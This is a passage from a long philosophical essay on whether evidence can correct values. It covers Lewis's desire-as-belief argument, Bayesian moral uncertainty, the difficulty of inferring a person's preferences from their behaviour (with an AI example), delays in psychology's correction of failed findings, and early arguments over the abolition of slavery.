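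But V(A) = P(A°) must still hold after the agent learns A. The agent's degree of belief that the bypass would be good is then P(A°|A), the probability of A° given A. Since learning A has not changed V(A), P(A°|A) = P(A°). The bypass being built and its being good must therefore be independent, so learning one does not change how likely the agent thinks the other is.

A single update by Bayes' rule can break this independence. Suppose that A and A° are independent and each has probability 1/2, so the four combinations (both true, only A, only A°, neither) have probability 1/4 each. A well-informed councillor then tells the agent that at least one of the two is true. This rules out "neither" and leaves three cases with probability 1/3 each. A° is true in two of them, so P(A°) rises to 2/3. But A° is true in only one of the two cases where A is true, so P(A°|A) is still 1/2.

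The councillor's tip ruled out no world in which the town builds the bypass, so the average value of those worlds is unchanged and V(A) remains 1/2. The agent now believes to degree 2/3 that the bypass would be good but wants it to degree 1/2, which violates the requirement that the two be equal. Hájek and Pettit add in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that requiring only near equality or proportionality would not help, because other evidence can drive desire and belief much further apart.

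### Ways around the contradiction

The councillor's tip is a peculiar thing to learn, and Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, suspects that this is the weak point. Even if an agent must always update by Bayes' rule, there may be statements it can't learn in isolation. This doubt is reasonable, but the opponent would then have to say which statements agents can learn, and why "A, or A is good" is not among them.

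Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest changing the measure of desire. Jeffrey's theory values an act partly for good outcomes that it merely indicates, whereas causal decision theory values it only for what it would bring about. Learning that someone has done A may change an agent's view of what A would bring about, so invariance is no longer guaranteed. However, Williams shows that on the usual formulations of causal decision theory the contradiction returns for an agent that already knows the relevant chances or causal relationships. One formulation avoids it, but he thinks that formulation has other faults. Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation may apply only to extremely idealized agents. That would be an awkward defence of a thesis about rationality, since an agent would have to reason less well to satisfy it.

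Others deny Invariance within Jeffrey's own theory. Orri Stefánsson argued this first, and *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) develops the argument. Jeffrey's V(A) is usually understood as the news value of A, or how welcome it would be to learn A. Someone who is almost sure she will survive the day is not thrilled to hear that she will. Once she is certain, it is no longer news, and its value falls to zero.

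Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that this dispute is about where to put the zero. If an agent learns that it is in the worse of two worlds that were equally likely, one worth +1 and the other −1, we can leave the value of that world at −1 or move the zero and call it 0. Either way, that world is still worse than the other by the same amount. Schwarz compares the disagreement to one over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. He seems to be right, and if so, denying Invariance does little to help Lewis's opponent, because the bypass calculation still works on the original scale.

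In any case, the equation has a simpler fault, which is that it treats goodness as all or nothing. A 2015 draft of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the equation you want it to a degree close to 1. But you want both of them saved about twice as much, and a degree of belief cannot exceed 1. Campbell's survey of the debate lists Daskal, Byrne and Hájek, and several others among those who think that Lewis refuted a poor version of his opponents' view and that his argument fails against better versions.

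*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) gives the best known of these, proposing that a rational agent wants a thing to the degree that it expects good from it. If saving Ann brings 1 unit of good and saving both brings 2, the agent wants the second twice as much, even if it is nearly certain about both. This version is consistent with decision theory, but it doesn't commit anyone to very much. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents can both accept it, because they disagree about what makes a world good. If the agent's own desires settle that, the rival fishery owner already satisfies Broome's condition.

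*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) defends the original equation by reinterpreting "A is good" (A°). Campbell argues that if the equation is true, an agent's degree of belief in A° must be the probability, given A, that a good state of affairs obtains. Because this probability is already conditional on A, learning A cannot change it. Lewis had argued elsewhere that no ordinary statement's probability can always equal a conditional probability in this way. Campbell concedes that this gives Lewis a different objection, but considers it controversial.

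Even if Campbell is right, his account does not let evidence correct final values. His agent wants A to the degree that A makes H likely, where H is "a good state of affairs obtains", and he allows H to differ between agents. Suppose the rival's H is a river full of dead fish. Evidence will show him which acts lead to H, as it did with the drain, but never that he has the wrong H.

Hájek and Pettit loosen the meaning of "good" further. If "the bypass would be good" means something like "I approve of the bypass", it expresses a different claim whenever the agent's attitudes change, so it can continue to match the agent's desires. Lewis called this solution "too easy". It also makes disagreement hard to understand. If the warden calls the fish kill bad and the rival calls it good, each correctly reports an attitude, and neither contradicts the other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who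 assume they are built alike can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that someone has made a mistake. That is plausible for two wardens, but the rival has no reason to assume such a likeness to the warden. The assumption would be even harder to justify for a mind that did not develop as human minds do.

Bradley and List do the opposite and keep facts and values strictly apart. They describe each possible world as a pair made up of all the facts and all the truths about what is good. The probability of the pair is the probability of the facts times the probability of the truths about what is good. Under this condition, Lewis's equation and Invariance are consistent, and they stay consistent however many facts the agent learns. This result does not cover the councillor's tip, which mixes a fact with a value.

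No fact can then change the agent's beliefs about the good. When the probabilities are multiplied like this, P(A°|E) = P(A°) for every purely factual piece of evidence E, provided that A° is purely about value. Since the agent's desires follow its beliefs about goodness perfectly, such evidence can't change its desires either. Bradley and List do not insist on the condition. If an agent thinks that facts and values are correlated, they would give up Invariance instead, because learning A may then reasonably change how good A seems.

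Lewis's theorem refutes one equation, which leaves open the possibility that evidence can change values. The replies to the theorem don't provide a way for it to do so. For evidence to change an agent's values, the agent's probabilities must connect facts with values, and something has to determine what those connections are.

### An agent that is unsure what matters

Take a second warden, who knows that the waste is poisonous but is unsure whether the death of a fish matters. She gives each answer a probability of 1/2. If fish do not matter, leaving the drain open is worth 10, and if they do, it is worth 0. Shutting it is worth 6 either way. Leaving it open therefore has an expected value of 5, so she shuts it. (She has put both moral views on one scale, which is itself controversial.)

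She then reads that injured trout behave more normally after a dose of painkiller. This should raise her confidence that fish feel pain. Whether it should affect her confidence that their pain matters depends on Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the ratio

P(evidence | fish matter) / P(evidence | fish do not matter).

Neither the view that fish matter morally nor the view that they don't predicts how trout respond to drugs, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds stay the same. If she had already believed that all pain matters, the study would have changed her conclusion about fish, but only because of that moral belief.

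The warden needs an assumption about which observations are more likely if a given moral view is true. People often rely on the judgement of careful thinkers, so suppose she believes that a careful judge would condemn the fish kill with probability 0.8 if fish matter and 0.4 if they do not. She consults one, who condemns it, and her probability that fish matter rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A colleague thinks careful judges tend to rationalize squeamishness, so he swaps the two probabilities. After the same verdict, his probability that fish matter falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Leaving the drain open is then worth 6.7 to him, so he opens it. A third warden, who thinks such verdicts have nothing to do with moral truth, stays at 1/2.

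More evidence widens the wardens' disagreement, even though both apply Bayes' rule correctly. If they treat the judges as independent, then after ten condemnations the first warden is more than 99.9% sure that fish matter and the second is more than 99.9% sure that they do not.

Learning about the world also requires assumptions like these, but in that case bad ones lead to failures, as in Yudkowsky's argument. A person who distrusts a thermometer can test it in boiling water. But if the colleague who distrusts careful judges opens the drain, the fish will die exactly as he predicted, and nothing in that result will conflict with his view of judges.

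He is still open to some correction. If the judges he distrusts also condemn torture, which he is certain is wrong, he has some reason to think better of them. But this check relies on a moral conviction he already has, so it has the same limits as any other reflection on one's own values. W. V. Quine and Peter Railton disagreed about whether morality has anything closer to an experimental result. The history of abolition is a better test of that than an invented example about a river.

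Unlike the fishery owner, all three wardens also want to do whatever turns out to be right. This final value stays fixed while they learn what it requires. Uncertainty about values therefore makes an agent correctable only if it already cares about the answer, as the friend who bought the wrong present did.

### Reading wants from behaviour

AI researchers have tried to build agents with a similar kind of uncertainty. They give the agent the aim of satisfying a person's preferences, leave it unsure what those preferences are, and let it infer them from the person's behaviour. This replaces a question about moral truth with one about what a person wants, which seems like an ordinary factual question. Behaviour is also plentiful and easy to record.

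In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, with whatever biases and lapses the person has. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, a description of what the person would do in every situation, and has to find a p and an R such that p(R) = π.

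Many pairs of planner p and reward function R fit the same behaviour. A man who buys cigarettes every evening may want to smoke and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want to quit and have a weak will. He might even want above all never to smoke again, but have a planner that reliably does the opposite of what he wants. Since p can be anything, for any reward function there is some planner that will produce his behaviour from it. Watching him for longer does not help, because the pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation he could be in. An observer who knew R could work out p, and one who knew p could at least narrow down R, but behaviour alone provides neither.

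Armstrong and Mindermann's less obvious result is that an observer cannot work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of his behaviour, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data. Some of the simplest pairings of a planner with a set of wants are absurd. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly to do whatever he does at each moment. In another, he is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite. In a third, he wants nothing, and his planner just produces his usual actions. Each takes barely more information to describe than the behaviour itself. A realistic account, which lists human biases and human wants separately, is likely to take more because it contains facts about the person that his behaviour does not determine, so a preference for simplicity may well lead the observer away from the truth.

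It would matter which pair a machine settled on, even though both would predict the man's purchases perfectly. An AI that took him to be rational would keep his cupboard full of cigarettes, while one that took him to be weak-willed might lock it.

Despite all this, people understand one another because they make assumptions. They assume that a man who snatches his hand from a stove dislikes being burned, and that someone who says he wants to quit usually means it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that a machine needs some of them too and cannot get them from observation alone. Their theorem leaves open whether the necessary assumptions are complicated and whether designers could write down good enough ones, but it does mean that the machine cannot discover by watching that it has the wrong ones. If it locks the cupboard and the man complains, the complaint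 is one more piece of behaviour. It is evidence against locking the cupboard only if the machine already assumes that complaints express what people want rather than what an addiction makes them say.

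## Failed replications in psychology and how slowly science drops a false finding

The wardens in the river example revised their beliefs as soon as a test result arrived. Scientists take longer, even on plain questions of fact. If false beliefs can last for decades among people whose job is to find them, slow progress on values would not by itself show that feedback works differently for values. Psychology has unusually good measurements of this delay. Since 2015, researchers have repeated hundreds of published studies in psychology and neighbouring fields, and others have counted how often scientists kept citing the ones that failed to replicate.

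### The self-correction thesis

The self-correction thesis, the claim that the methods of science remove its errors in the long run, is usually traced to the American philosopher Charles Peirce. In an 1898 lecture he said that inquiry has a "vital power of self-correction", so people who start with mistaken ideas will still reach the truth if they keep investigating. The thesis works best for sampling. Suppose half the beans in a sack are white, and someone estimates the share by drawing beans at random. After 100 draws the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and after 10,000 by about half a point. Continuing the same procedure corrects the error from an unlucky start.

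Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, objected in 1973 that Peirce had argued that sampling corrects itself and then claimed the same for science as a whole. According to Laudan, a self-correcting method has to both expose a false hypothesis and supply a better one. Drawing more beans does both, since the new sample shows that the old figure was wrong and provides a replacement. An experiment that refutes a theory of memory doesn't show which theory to believe instead, and the next guess may be no closer to the truth.

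Peirce's thesis also doesn't specify how long correction will take. *Scientific Utopia* (2012), a paper on reforming psychology, accepts that self-correction occurs but objects to the word "eventually". Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, adds that nobody knows how long we would have to wait to be 90% sure that the share of correct findings had risen. That share can also fall. Phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull, produced false findings through much of the nineteenth century and were confident in them. Ioannidis is not persuaded by the reply that aeroplanes fly and computers work, because the number of true findings can grow while the number of false ones grows faster.

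A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether its result holds. Ioannidis, a medical researcher at Stanford, sorted psychology's published discoveries by whether they were true and what happened when someone tried to replicate them. He roughly estimated that replication had corrected very few of the false ones.

| | Replication gives the right answer | Replication gives the wrong answer | Nobody replicates |
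|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is true | Optimal: 1% or less | False nonreplication: far below 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
| Discovery is false | Self-correcting: 1% or less | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

The 53% comes from a calculation. If psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their small studies detect a real effect only 35% of the time, they make 35 true discoveries. The usual threshold for statistical significance lets through 5% of the 900 false hypotheses by luck, which adds 45 false discoveries. So 45 of the 80 discoveries, or 56%, are false, and Ioannidis subtracted about 3 percentage points for the few that someone had tried to replicate.

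The result depends heavily on the assumption that one hypothesis in ten is true, and nobody had measured the actual proportion. If half were true, the same arithmetic would give 175 true discoveries and 25 false ones, so only 12.5% of discoveries would be false. Ioannidis allowed for a false share of anywhere from 30% to 95% across different parts of psychology, partly because biased reporting could push it above the calculated figure.

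He had firmer evidence that hardly anyone was checking findings. A search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900 had found that about 1% of papers were replications, and fewer than half of those came from an entirely new team. Only 18% included a direct replication, which follows the original procedure as closely as possible. The rest were conceptual replications, which test the same idea in a different way. *Scientific Utopia* points out that psychologists use these only to confirm. If one succeeds, they count it in favour of the original finding, and if it fails, they conclude that it tested something else.

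Most of the obstacles on Ioannidis's list concern what researchers and journals choose to report. Studies that find no effect tend to stay unpublished. Researchers may keep adding data and analyses until they get a significant result, and outsiders often lack the data to check it. Editors and reviewers have also looked down on replications, so a psychologist who doubted a famous result could spend a year testing it and get "only headaches instead of any credit". These incentives favoured a striking claim over an honest "we don't know", much as some tests for language models reward a confident guess.

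### Repeating the studies

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large team of psychologists, published replications of 100 studies that had appeared in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Nearly all the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) reports that 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction. The replicators themselves judged 39% successful, and the average effect was about half its original size, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. If all the original effects had been real, at least 89% should have replicated.

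A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* describes several cases from the 2015 project in which the original researchers found faults in the replicators' data, and criticises the project for still listing these replications as failures. The effect may also depend on some condition that nobody has identified, as Lakens (2025) explains in *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*. Psychologists favoured this explanation during an earlier crisis of confidence in the 1960s and 1970s. It is sometimes true, but any two experiments differ in some way, so anyone who wants to defend a finding can use it.

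The most thorough evidence now comes from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which covers 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from psychology to economics and education. About half (49.3%) replicated. The replications used enough data to be almost certain of detecting a typical effect at its original size, so too little data explains few of the failures. However, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

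Any single success rate depends heavily on a judgement about what counts as a successful replication. The same project tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the old data with the new, so the original result counts towards its own replication. Some of the decline was also to be expected, because the project tested only positive results, which by chance include more overestimates than underestimates. Even so, on most of these measures, a reader who trusted a random positive finding would have been wrong about as often as right.

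### Who stopped citing the failures?

Replication is feedback on a belief, but it can correct the belief only if people hear about it. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) compared citations of 98 articles that the 2015 project had tried to replicate, before and after the replications appeared. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by an estimated 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original article also cited its replication.

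Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, followed 95 replications from the same project and also found little evidence of a change, whichever definition of a successful replication he used. Both studies examined largely the same articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent. If the 2015 project was unusual in some way, both results would be affected.

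Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, added replications from economics and from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, bringing the total to 80 papers. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year. It narrowed by only about one after the replications came out, and that change may have been chance. In a sample of later articles that cited the failed papers, 12% acknowledged the failure.

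Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers are more lenient with interesting results, which would explain why unreliable papers attract so many readers. They could not test this directly. But experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the outcomes fairly well, so at least some of the doubts predated the new data.

Citation counts don't show whether the citing articles accept a finding or criticize it, so Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, read the citing articles. They chose four effects that large groups of laboratories had tried and failed to replicate. The best known is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so that resisting one temptation leaves less for the next. The original 1998 experiment had 67 participants and found an effect of about two standard deviations.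 In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

This made almost no difference to the reputation of the 1998 paper. It had 191 citations in 2015 and 199 in 2019. The share of favourable citations went from 79% to 77%, and about four in five articles that cited the paper did not mention the replication. Correction went further with facial feedback, the claim that people find cartoons funnier when they hold their faces in a smile. Yearly citations of that study fell from 56 to 41, the share that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of citing articles that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

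Across all four effects, scientists cited both the original study and the replication in 60 articles and still sided with the original. They explained why in 31 of those articles, usually by pointing to a difference in method, and offered no defence in the other 29. For ego depletion the methods did differ, because the 23 laboratories had used a computer task from an experiment published in 2014 instead of the 1998 procedure.

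Over 88% of the articles that cited the 2014 experiment also cited the failed replication. The sample is tiny, since only 36 articles had ever cited the 2014 experiment, compared with almost 2,000 for the 1998 paper. Still, the high rate suggests that specialists in the topic knew about the failure, while the much larger group who cited the famous paper in passing did not.

The strongest evidence of correction comes from Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They collected 228 papers that had failed to replicate, estimated how citations to such papers normally rise and fall with age, and checked whether each paper's citations dropped below that curve after the failure. In the first 14 years after publication, failure was associated with a fall from about 24 citations a year to 21, or 14%. The decline grew with each year.

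### Why the estimates differ

Von Hippel's 5% to 9% and the 14% found by Clark and colleagues are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Both estimates are declines, and with 98 articles, a moderate decline can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could have missed a decline that builds up slowly, because their data stopped in 2019, when some of their replications were barely a year old.

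Von Hippel also compared failed papers with papers that had replicated successfully, whereas Clark and colleagues compared citations of failed papers before and after the replications. Psychologists became more suspicious of small, surprising experiments in general after about 2012. This would have reduced citations of many papers at about the time their replications came out, and Clark and colleagues' method would count that drop as an effect of the replications, a problem they acknowledge. A general loss of trust would affect von Hippel's two groups more equally, so his lower figure may be nearer the effect of the replications themselves. His figure may also be lower because all the failures he studied appeared in a single report of a hundred replications, where scientists could more easily overlook each one.

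In economics, Coupé and Reed paired replicated studies with others that had almost the same citation history and found no loss of citations from a failed replication. This design deals with the objection to Clark and colleagues, but heavily cited papers rarely have a close match. In their strictest comparison, half of the replicated papers had been cited six times or fewer before the replication. Papers that so few people use have little influence to lose, so the result may not apply to famous ones. Wallrich and Röseler (2026), in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, are now applying a matched design to a database of more than 1,000 replications from many fields, which should help settle how large the effect is.

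None of these figures measures belief directly. A citation may be a criticism, so a finding's reputation could fall while its citation count held steady, although the articles that Hardwicke and colleagues read suggest that this is uncommon. Citations could also fall while a false belief spread. Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* notes that a finding can become so familiar that researchers build on it without citing the original paper. Academic citations also don't record what happens outside universities. Treves, Chinn and Krofel (2026) use the term "vampire" articles for irreproducible work that people keep citing with approval, including in public policy.

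The true effect could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than 14%. But even 14% is a modest response to learning that a finding may not be real, and most articles that cited the papers after they failed to replicate did not mention the failure.

### Cold fusion, ammonia and the infant thymus

Physicists rejected a much more exciting claim in a few months. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Von Hippel writes in *When Does Science Self-Correct?* that critics found inconsistencies in the results within six months, several laboratories reported failing to reproduce them, and the US Department of Energy eventually refused to fund further work. A handful of believers continued the research, but nearly everyone else moved on to other work.

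Von Hippel's main case is from 1900, when the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald announced that he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. The process would have let factories make fertilizer from air, and Ostwald offered it to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. BASF gave it to a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, who could get no more than a few drops. Bosch eventually worked out that Ostwald's iron catalyst sometimes contained a little iron nitride. This impurity supplied the nitrogen in the ammonia, so production stopped when the nitride ran out. Ostwald blamed an "inexperienced, know-nothing chemist", but he could not make the process work at BASF either and withdrew his patent application.

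Bosch answered a narrow question, and his answer did not produce a working process. Another chemist, Fritz Haber, produced one nine years later. This fits Laudan's distinction, since BASF could quickly find out that a method was wrong but had no comparable way to find the right one.

Von Hippel attributes the speed of these corrections to their practical importance. BASF could not sell fertilizer it could not make, however eminent the inventor. But if a psychologist cites ego depletion in an article's introduction and it is false, the error will not affect the rest of the article. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) proposes a similar mechanism inside science. Once researchers accept a false claim as fact, it starts to conflict with other facts, until the field has to re-examine it. Journals then welcome results that disprove the claim, because these resolve a puzzle.

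If this explanation is right, an error should last until somebody depends on it and be exposed soon afterwards. Haber's later career partly bears this out. After the First World War he tried to extract gold from sea water to pay Germany's reparations, relying on an 1878 estimate of 65 micrograms per litre. His backers equipped a laboratory on an ocean liner, and at sea in 1923 he found less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he expected. Haber's reliance on the estimate did expose the error, but only at the first step that required the figure to be right, which came after years of work on extraction methods.

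A medical error from the same period is much harder to reconcile with this account. In the early twentieth century, doctors believed that some infants died suddenly because the thymus, a gland in the chest, was too large and pressed on the windpipe. They had judged its normal size largely from dissected bodies of people who had died after long illness or hunger, both of which shrink the gland, so a healthy baby's thymus looked swollen. From 1907 into the 1950s, doctors in the United States used X-rays to shrink the thymus in thousands of infants.

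People relied on this belief to protect babies' lives, but treating patients did not show that it was false. The X-rays did shrink the gland, and most of the babies survived, as they would have without treatment. A doctor who kept careful records would have seen a treatment that seemed to work. The harm appeared years later, in other doctors' clinics. In 1950, a report on 28 children with thyroid cancer found that about a third had received X-rays to the thymus as infants.

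People who rely on a false belief will therefore discover that it is false only if they can see the resulting failure, the failure comes soon enough for them to connect it to the belief, and it is hard to blame on something else. Bosch's empty flask met all three conditions. Von Hippel points out that chemists must specify temperature, pressure and catalyst, so they cannot blame a failed reaction on dozens of unnamed circumstances. Psychologists can often blame a failed replication on such circumstances, and most of the defences that Hardwicke and colleagues collected did so.

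The condition also explains how a false effect in psychology can survive many attempts to build on it. Suppose 40 laboratories test consequences of an effect that does not exist. About two will get a significant result by luck, one of them in the expected direction. If only that one publishes, the journals contain another success, while each of the other 39 laboratories knows only about its own disappointing experiment and may blame its own mistakes. Their experiments failed because the effect does not exist, but nobody could see the failures together.

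Three or four historical cases can show that dependence is not enough, but they can't show how often it works. Von Hippel chose cold fusion and ammonia because chemistry and physics had dealt with them well. His evidence that other errors in the natural sciences are dropped quickly comes mostly from what colleagues have told him. They also tell him that false results last longer where only one laboratory has the equipment to check them, which is what the explanation predicts.

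### Three delays

A false finding stays in use until someone detects the error, someone publishes the correction, and the people who rely on the finding change what they do. Any of these steps can take years, and speeding up one may not speed up the others.

Detection was slow in both psychology cases above. Large replications came 18 years after the first ego-depletion experiment and 28 years after the one on smiling. Even mistakes that are visible on the page can go unnoticed. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found image problems in 243 articles on a type of brain haemorrhage. Nobody had previously flagged the problems in 95% of these articles, though some were more than ten years old.

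A correction that specialists already know about can then be delayed because nobody publishes it. In an editorial quoted by Lakens, Anthony Greenwald wrote during psychology's first crisis that he could not say how serious the replication problem was because most failures "do not receive public report". Scientists at the drug company Amgen later tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, and only 6 of the results held up, the 11% that *Scientific Utopia* cites. A company that depends on research has a commercial motive to correct its own plans, but not necessarily everyone else's. Amgen's scientists did not reveal which studies had failed, so other laboratories could go on using them.

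Even a formal correction may come too late or leave mistakes behind. Of 55 corrected articles in the haemorrhage research, 9 still had faulty images. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) covers 172 papers by one nutrition researcher that four other scientists reported to the journals in 2019. Editors had put notices on 102 of them, on average five years after publication, and had retracted only 23. Citations of such papers typically peak after about four to five and a half years. By the time a notice appeared, other researchers had built the results into their own work, and the notices had little effect on later citations.

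Earlier research found that retraction had a much stronger effect. Coupé and Reed cite two estimates from biomedicine, in which retracted papers lost 65% and 69% of their yearly citations compared with similar papers. The nutrition case involves a single researcher, and most of its notices were milder than a retraction, so it does not overturn those estimates. Together, the estimates and the nutrition case suggest that scientists respond more to a clear, official verdict than to a failed replication, provided the verdict comes early enough. But few false findings are retracted, because journals generally reserve retraction for misconduct or serious error, and a result can be false without either.

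In the thymus case, the longest delay was the last one, between publication and action. In 1931 a British committee concluded that the supposed disease did not exist, but American doctors went on irradiating infants for about two more decades. They had little reason to look for the report, since their own patients seemed to be doing well. Psychologists who have never read a replication are in a similar position. Hardwicke and colleagues mention an experiment in which psychologists modestly revised their stated beliefs after being shown replication results. This suggests that ignorance is part of the problem, though people may be more open-minded about a stranger's finding in an experiment than about one that supports their own career.

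Ignorance of failed replications is at least easy to remedy. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* project offers a plug-in for Zotero, a reference manager, that marks any study with a known replication. The project is also testing whether it helps to tell researchers with new manuscripts about such replications. The same information matters for AI systems that propose experiments. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that a system that searched only the older literature on ego depletion would find a coherent body of support for it.

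Notices and plug-ins still leave the decision to individual scientists. Psychology's institutions went further on ethics during the field's first crisis, when psychologists complained about replication and also worried that they were deceiving and distressing the people in their experiments. Lakens describes how American health officials worked to extend ethical review to the social sciences, and how the psychologists' association, expecting outside regulation, drew up its own principles. Review boards then changed how researchers treated participants, despite complaints about bureaucracy. But no one made replication compulsory, and forty years later psychologists were having the same argument about it.

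## The abolition of British slavery as a test of moral correction by experience

Psychologists are slow to drop a false finding, but they broadly agree on what would count against it. It is less clear what could count against a false moral belief. In the mid-eighteenth century most people in Britain took slavery for granted, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end it in most of the empire. If experience can correct a society's values, abolition should be one of the best examples.

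### Can anyone observe that an act is wrong?

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, accepted that beliefs and values both shape what people do, but he thought people could properly test only their beliefs. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse can check the prediction by looking at the sky, which does not depend on her theory, but we can judge an act "only by our moral standards themselves". Robert Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, quotes this passage and follows the argument it started between Quine and White.

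White replied that feelings can test ethical beliefs as observation tests scientific ones. A chemist who expects litmus paper to look red and sees green has to give something up, perhaps his theory, an earlier belief about the liquid, or his trust in his eyes. Similarly, a woman who believes that killing a human being is always wrong and that a fetus is a human being has to revise something if she has an abortion and does not feel that she did wrong. In both cases, experience conflicts with a whole set of beliefs without showing which one to drop. Sinclair lists Owen Flanagan with White among those who think Quine's own theory of knowledge supports treating moral claims as true or false.

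Quine answered that science rests on sentences such as "It's raining", which all speakers of the language who are present will accept or reject at once. "That's outrageous" might pass this test when a thug beats a disabled man in the street. But people also say it about acts that look outrageous only to someone with information that other witnesses lack. White thought this difference from science was a matter of degree, since physicists reading an instrument may say "That's green" using information that most people lack. He suggested requiring agreement only from most members of a suitable community.

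The slave trade is a hard case for White. John Newton captained slave ships and saw up close what happened on them. He was deeply religious, yet he had no moral scruples about the work, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. The people on his ship would not generally have agreed with "That's outrageous", and choosing a smaller community does not help White, because slave traders would have agreed that nothing was wrong.

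Observation can still expose some moral mistakes. Müller (2020), in *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, supposes that we believe our gardener never does wrong and that killing is always wrong. Together, these beliefs imply that the gardener has not killed the cook. If we then see him do it, one of our moral beliefs must be false. Most of us would give up our good opinion of the gardener, but what we saw would not refute someone who gave up the rule against killing instead. A congregation that thought respectable people never did anything monstrous, and then learned that respectable people ran the slave trade, could likewise conclude that the trade was not monstrous.

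Gilbert Harman and Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed about whether the wrongness of an act ever explains anything we observe. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed, the proton helps explain what she saw. In Harman's moral example, you come across youths burning a cat and see at once that it is wrong. Harman thought your upbringing was enough to explain your reaction, whether or not there was any fact about wrongness. Sturgeon thought the wrongness helped explain it.

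Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, calls this exchange a stalemate and tries to break it with research on how children acquire a conscience. Parents pass on their norms more effectively by pointing out how the child's behaviour hurts others than by relying on threats or withdrawing affection. So the victim's distress helps to shape the child's later moral judgement, along with the parents' approval. This is good evidence that moral learning responds to something outside the learner. But Harman could agree that children learn from a victim's distress and still deny that the wrongness of causing it explains anything further. Answering him seems to require saying which observable facts the moral facts are.

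### A traveller who learns what to want

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, identifies moral facts with facts about people's interests, and describes how those facts could correct both what people want and the norms they live by.

Railton begins with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk will make him worse. If he knew everything about his body and his situation, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Railton defines what is good for a person roughly as what their fully informed self would want them to seek in their actual circumstances. This is similar to the standard by which a value is mistaken if its holder would disown it on reflection.

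Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, which he knows from home, and drinks several lukewarm bottles because the taste comforts him. By morning he has recovered. After a few more such trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad and no longer wants milk. He may never find out why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism, in which trial and error preserves the wants that turn out well for the person who has them.

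Here the results change what Lonnie wants directly, without first correcting a belief about dehydration. He might even come to like clear drinks for their own sake. But this process depends on his dislike of feeling ill, which stayed the same throughout. A traveller who enjoyed nausea would have learned to order more milk. Railton can accept this, since he thinks what is good for people depends on what they are like. But it means Lonnie's experience corrected one want by means of another he already had.

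### When the wrong person feels the pain

Railton applies the idea to whole societies. He defines a practice as morally right to the extent that fully informed and rational people would approve of it if they counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A society that ignores some group's interests risks discontent. Morale falls and authority weakens, possibly while everyone still believes the society is just. The group and its allies then press for norms that take more account of its interests. Railton's examples include revolts against feudalism and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining.

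The comparison has a weakness, because Lonnie suffered from his own choice to drink milk, whereas when a planter makes a slave work through the night, the slave suffers, and the planter feels the effect only if the slave can make trouble for him. Railton agrees that the social mechanism is much less direct and reliable than the individual one, and that differences in power distort it.

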